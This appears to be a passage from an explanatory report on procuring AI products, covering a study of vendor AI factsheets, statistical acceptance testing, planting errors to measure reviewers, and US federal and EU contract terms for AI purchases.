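The easiest way to learn about a product is to ask the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly state and local public bodies in the United States, has a standard form for this, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions on matters such as training data, performance and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examines how the form works in practice. The team interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and two researchers scored 39 completed factsheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

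Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets got full marks on that, while 22 got the lowest mark on training data. Vendors reported no performance results in 21 factsheets, although 18 of those mentioned a metric. Vendors that gave numbers often left out what they had tested. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", from which a buyer can't tell how hard the questions were. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

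Some vendors answered the question about performance with a sales claim, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. A buyer may well want to know that, but it is not evidence of accuracy, because a product can cut writing time by encouraging people to skip the checks.

The vendors had reasons to withhold information even if they had nothing to hide. They expected that anything they wrote to a public body could be released under freedom-of-information laws and read by competitors. Many had built their products on another company's model and could not see its training data. They also regarded the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes many completed factsheets in a searchable registry. Some customers were happy with that. One city official wanted to know how a product solved the problem and did not care about the programming.

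To get vendors to fill in the form honestly, Kuehnert and colleagues call for different versions for different audiences and for incentives that reward real disclosure. Several interviewees suggested standard entries for the most common underlying models, which would spare small vendors questions they cannot answer. One agency's privacy specialist said a vendor had answered openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a "gotcha". Nobody has tested these ideas, and an agency on friendly terms with a vendor may be slower to reject its product.

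A contract could offer a stronger inducement by making the vendor financially responsible for its stated error rate. Suppose a vendor states a rate of 2% and agrees to refund the year's fee if the buyer finds eight or more errors in 150 randomly chosen outputs. The vendor would have to pay about 1% of the time if its claim is true, and about 99% of the time if the real rate is 10%. The promise costs an honest vendor very little, so a refusal to make it is also evidence about the claimed rate.

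The study is a limited guide to the whole market. Every vendor interviewed worked for a firm of 200 people or fewer, and none worked for a large model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Big vendors have more lawyers and test results, so they might disclose more or just word things more carefully. The researchers also worked with the coalition's leadership, though they still recommended that the coalition not certify products based on factsheets alone.

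### Testing the product before accepting it

The firm can test the product on its own invoices. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in n random outputs would be 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 149. So if the firm checks 149 randomly sampled outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.

A good product will often fail this test by bad luck. A buyer who takes a larger sample can allow for an error or two.

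| Errors allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% | 79% |

Failing the test does not show that a product is bad. Before the test starts, the buyer should choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed, since a buyer who keeps sampling until the result looks good can pass almost any product.

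The people doing the test also have to find the errors. The bookkeeper's ordinary $10 comparison catches only 80% of them, so 149 clean comparisons would show only that the true error rate is below about 2.5%. The firm would need 186 clean comparisons to lower that limit to 2%. It would do better to test on old invoices whose correct totals it has already settled.

How a firm chooses its test tasks matters as much as how many it tests. If one task in ten is hard, a random sample of 149 will include about 15 hard ones. That is enough to reveal a problem but not to measure it, so a firm that worries about credit notes should test them separately.

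OMB requires much of this in federal contracts. Its memo M-25-22 gives agencies the right to test a product regularly, for example every three or six months, and requires vendors to provide the access and time to do so. Agencies must test with data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to this data, and it should be as close as possible to the data the product handles in use. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but then it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

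### Testing the people who check

A product that passes still makes some mistakes, and the firm needs to know how many its staff catch. It can find out by planting known errors in outputs before staff review them. Staff should agree to the practice without knowing which outputs contain planted errors, and someone must remove any they miss before the firm pays a supplier.

Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The share they catch, d, is then 40%. With an error rate e of 5%, a loss L of $400 and a cost per check c of $10, the average cost of a checked task is

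c + (1 − d) × e × L = $10 + 0.6 × 0.05 × $400 = $22.

An unchecked task still costs $20. The firm is spending $10 on a check that prevents $8 of losses. It can fix this by catching a larger share of errors, cutting the cost of the check, or both.

| Review | Average cost of a checked task |
|---|---|
| Catches 40% of errors and costs $10 | $22 |
| Catches 40% and costs $5 | $17 |
| Catches 80% and costs $10 | $14 |
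| Catches 80% and costs $5 | $9 |

If the firm cannot improve the review, dropping it would save $2 a task. That may be acceptable for routine invoices if delegating each one is worth more than $20 to the firm and the firm bears the losses itself. Dropping the review is much harder to justify when a wrong answer would hurt a patient or a job applicant, and in those cases the firm should stop using the assistant for the task.

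Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors the review catches. If it catches 20 of them, a standard calculation puts the true share between about 28% and 54%, a range that includes the 50% at which the review would break even. If it catches 80 out of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%, and the firm can be fairly sure the review is losing money.

The planted errors also have to be rare enough to keep the test realistic. Reviewers who find a mistake in every second output will soon become more alert than usual. At one error in every 50 tasks, planting 50 errors takes 2,500 tasks. An office of 50 people who each delegate 90 tasks a month would get through those in under three weeks, while one bookkeeper would take more than two years. The test should also record how many correct outputs reviewers reject, because a team that rejected everything would catch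 every planted error.

### Terms to settle before signing

A product that passes both tests can still change after the firm signs. The GSA clause addresses this in several ways, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy them. Before a vendor retires or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the customer access to the successor while the old model is still running. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, which gives the customer time to rerun the acceptance test and reject a worse model.

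Vendors can change a model without changing its name. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the vendor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes outputs less truthful, degrades performance or weakens safeguards. Zava points out that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, so this is not advance warning. The seven days do not start if the vendor never looks for such effects.

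Default settings need their own contract term. M-25-22 tells agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product they already use. The building firm could also ask that new features stay off and approval settings stay as they are until its own administrator changes them. A term that requires notice only of "weakened safeguards" may not be enough, because a vendor may regard a change like Claude Code's move to automated approval as strengthening them. Covering any change to approval settings avoids that dispute.

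The GSA clause also requires vendors to use reasonable efforts to make a model acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The wording sets no measurable standard, but a buyer could add one by checking whether the answers a product marks as doubtful are wrong more often than its other answers.

Logs make later checks possible. For AI agents, the GSA clause requires a summary of the steps the system took, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and the access human reviewers had, to the extent the system records them. A log can show whether a reviewer opened an invoice, but not whether they read it carefully. Zava advises pulling one of these summaries during a pilot and checking what is missing.

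The contract should also specify how long logs must be kept, because a wrong payment may be discovered months later. US agencies cannot assume that records law will preserve the logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether an output or audit trail counts as one depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it for a decision.

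Vendors and buyers both need to report incidents. The GSA clause requires vendors to report a material violation of its terms within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Agencies must give staff a way to report language-model outputs that break the government's accuracy and neutrality principles. A private firm could also ask its vendor to pass on errors that other customers report. If the assistant often misread credit notes, the bookkeeper would then learn of the problem before an error cost her firm $400.

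The remaining option is for the vendor to bear a share of the firm's losses. A 0.2% share would have cancelled the vendor's gain from the bookkeeper's false confidence, but a firm can claim only for losses it discovers. If it discovers one in five, the vendor has to bear about 1% of those to cancel the gain, which is small enough for a vendor to accept.

The GSA clause caps a vendor's liability at 25% of the order, but only for the cost of removing its system after the government ends a contract for cause. For most buyers, a more useful provision is that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A vendor could not then promise accuracy in the contract and disclaim it in the terms of service. Microsoft's consumer terms made such a disclaimer by describing Copilot as entertainment.

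### Renewing on verified results

At renewal, the cost of a correct result is a better figure than the number of active users. It includes the seat, the time spent on checks and the losses from uncaught errors. For the bookkeeper who checks her work, the seat costs $25, checking costs $860 and uncaught errors cost $344, or $14.43 for each correct total. For the one who checks nothing, the seat costs $25 and uncaught errors cost $1,840, or $21.34 for each correct total.

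The firm can estimate the losses by having someone redo a random sample of finished work each quarter. This takes far less time than checking everything, and it also shows whether the error rate has changed since the acceptance test. Paying the vendor per audited outcome would make the price depend on measured results.

In M-25-22, which covers renewals as well as new contracts, OMB tells agencies to evaluate periodically whether a system is worth its cost and risk. Where practicable, they should also decide in advance what would make them stop using it. Before agencies reward a vendor for meeting a target, they must consider carefully whether the target reflects the results they want.

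A later policy could have the opposite effect. Since 31 March 2026, new federal IT contracts have had to require vendors to disclose usage and prices, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*. This will help agencies cancel unused seats and compare prices. But managers tend to act on the figures they have, and agencies will now receive usage figures automatically, while someone still has to collect accuracy figures.

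Lock-in, the cost of switching vendors, affects safety because a firm that cannot afford to leave has little real choice at renewal. M-25-22 requires terms that reduce lock-in, such as portable data and models and transparent prices, and suggests favouring vendors that do not require a minimum spend. A minimum spend is a particular problem for checked use because it gives the customer, as well as the vendor, a reason to want more use. A firm that has already paid for 90 tasks a month will be reluctant to stop at 70.

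### Public purchasing rules compared

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, a European counterpart to the US rules, turn many of the AI Act's duties into contractual promises. A public buyer that adopts them now can hold a supplier to those duties before the postponed rules apply. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

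| Rules | Testing | Human oversight | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, for high-impact federal uses | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | Trained staff, a way to intervene, and appeals for those affected | Mainly left to M-25-22 |
| M-25-22, for federal purchases | Regular tests on data the vendor should not see | Contracts must support the duties in M-25-21 | Portable data and models, transparent prices |
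| GSA clause, for language models | Government benchmarks on the product as staff use it | Logs, and a right to suspend use at any time | Reasonable efforts to give early access to a successor |
| EU model clauses, full version | Accuracy and robustness, with a right to audit | Oversight by design, logs, and help explaining individual decisions | Terms on data sets and handing them over |

None of these sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. A buyer could comply with all four without ever planting an error to test its reviewers. The EU clauses also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches them and adds nothing has no acceptance test.

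Two of the US rules differ on everyday office software. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, but the GSA clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This coverage matters because vendors often bundle AI with such software.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) also requires agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into contracts for language models (Department of Energy, 2026). Agencies should make payment conditional on meeting some of the related disclosure duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Withholding payment is a quicker penalty than a lawsuit. The guidance mainly concerns political bias, so it may do little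 about arithmetic errors. It expires in December 2027.

### Whether agencies comply

The best evidence so far concerns M-25-21, which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around high-impact AI and required them to stop any use that fell short. AI counts as high-impact if it is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others still had steps to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified uses so that the requirements no longer applied.

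Reclassifying a use can be right if the original label was too cautious. It is also far cheaper than testing a system and training people to oversee it. FedScoop found in a separate article that agencies varied substantially in how many high-impact uses they disclosed for 2025. If agencies also interpret the definition differently, their different missions can explain only part of that variation.

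How strictly hiring software is overseen depends on how the rules classify it. The US federal personnel office has told agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). The EU's AI Act treats such systems as high-risk, so once its oversight duties apply, a recruiter in Europe could face much stricter duties than a US federal recruiter using similar software.

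Agencies can also waive the high-impact safeguards, but they must publish and justify their waivers, according to the National Law Review. The latest version of the Department of Homeland Security's own directive goes further, letting the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that experts warned about this.

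All of this evidence is about paperwork and deadlines, so it does not show whether reviewers caught more errors. The GSA clause is less than two months old, too recent for any record of compliance. The EU clauses are voluntary, and there appear to be no public figures on how many contracts include them.

### Small buyers, changing models and tools nobody bought

A vendor with billions in revenue is unlikely to rewrite its contract for the building firm, which pays $15,000 a year. Even the US government had to accept a weaker term. GSA's March 2026 draft required vendors to provide access to a successor model, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but the final clause requires only reasonable efforts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a later draft, though the main complaints reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments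 show* (Will, 2026) were about open-source AI and the neutrality principles.

The most useful steps need little or no help from the vendor. A small firm can test the product on old invoices, plant errors, budget for checks and avoid long contracts. It can also share the work with similar firms. If ten firms each checked 15 outputs, together they would have the 150 that one firm would struggle to find, though their invoices would have to be similar enough for a combined average to be useful. Kuehnert and colleagues likewise suggest that public bodies tell each other about their experience with vendors.

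Buying through an intermediary weakens the customer's position further. Under the GSA clause, a vendor whose product runs on another company's model has only to pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts on access to a successor. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tool to close on the same day. A customer that had built its tests in that tool would have had to replace them just when it needed to test a new model.

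Vendors release new versions every few months, and each one makes the old acceptance test less relevant. A small monthly sample is a poor substitute for retesting, because fifty outputs would contain at least one error 92% of the time if the error rate had risen to 5%, but also 64% of the time if it were still 2%. Rerunning the 149 solved invoices works better and would cost about $21 at the token prices used earlier. A spreadsheet could compare the totals. The firm should replace some of the invoices each time, in case the vendor has learned from them.

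A firm's contracts with AI vendors don't cover tools that employees use on their own. If an employee pastes invoices into a free chatbot, her employer has no logs, no notice of changes and nobody to claim against. The Melbourne survey found that many employees hide their AI use, so managers may not know how common this is. Strict controls can increase this use, because a bookkeeper who finds the approved assistant slow can open another one in a browser tab. The firm therefore has its own reason to remove steps that slow employees down without catching errors, and to spend the time saved on checks that do catch them.

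Suppliers and consultants also use AI that the customer did not buy. The GSA clause generally does not apply to tools that contractors use internally, so it would probably not have covered a report like Deloitte's for the Australian government. As a partial remedy, M-25-22 suggests asking contractors to disclose when they use AI in their work. The customer then knows which references to check before paying.
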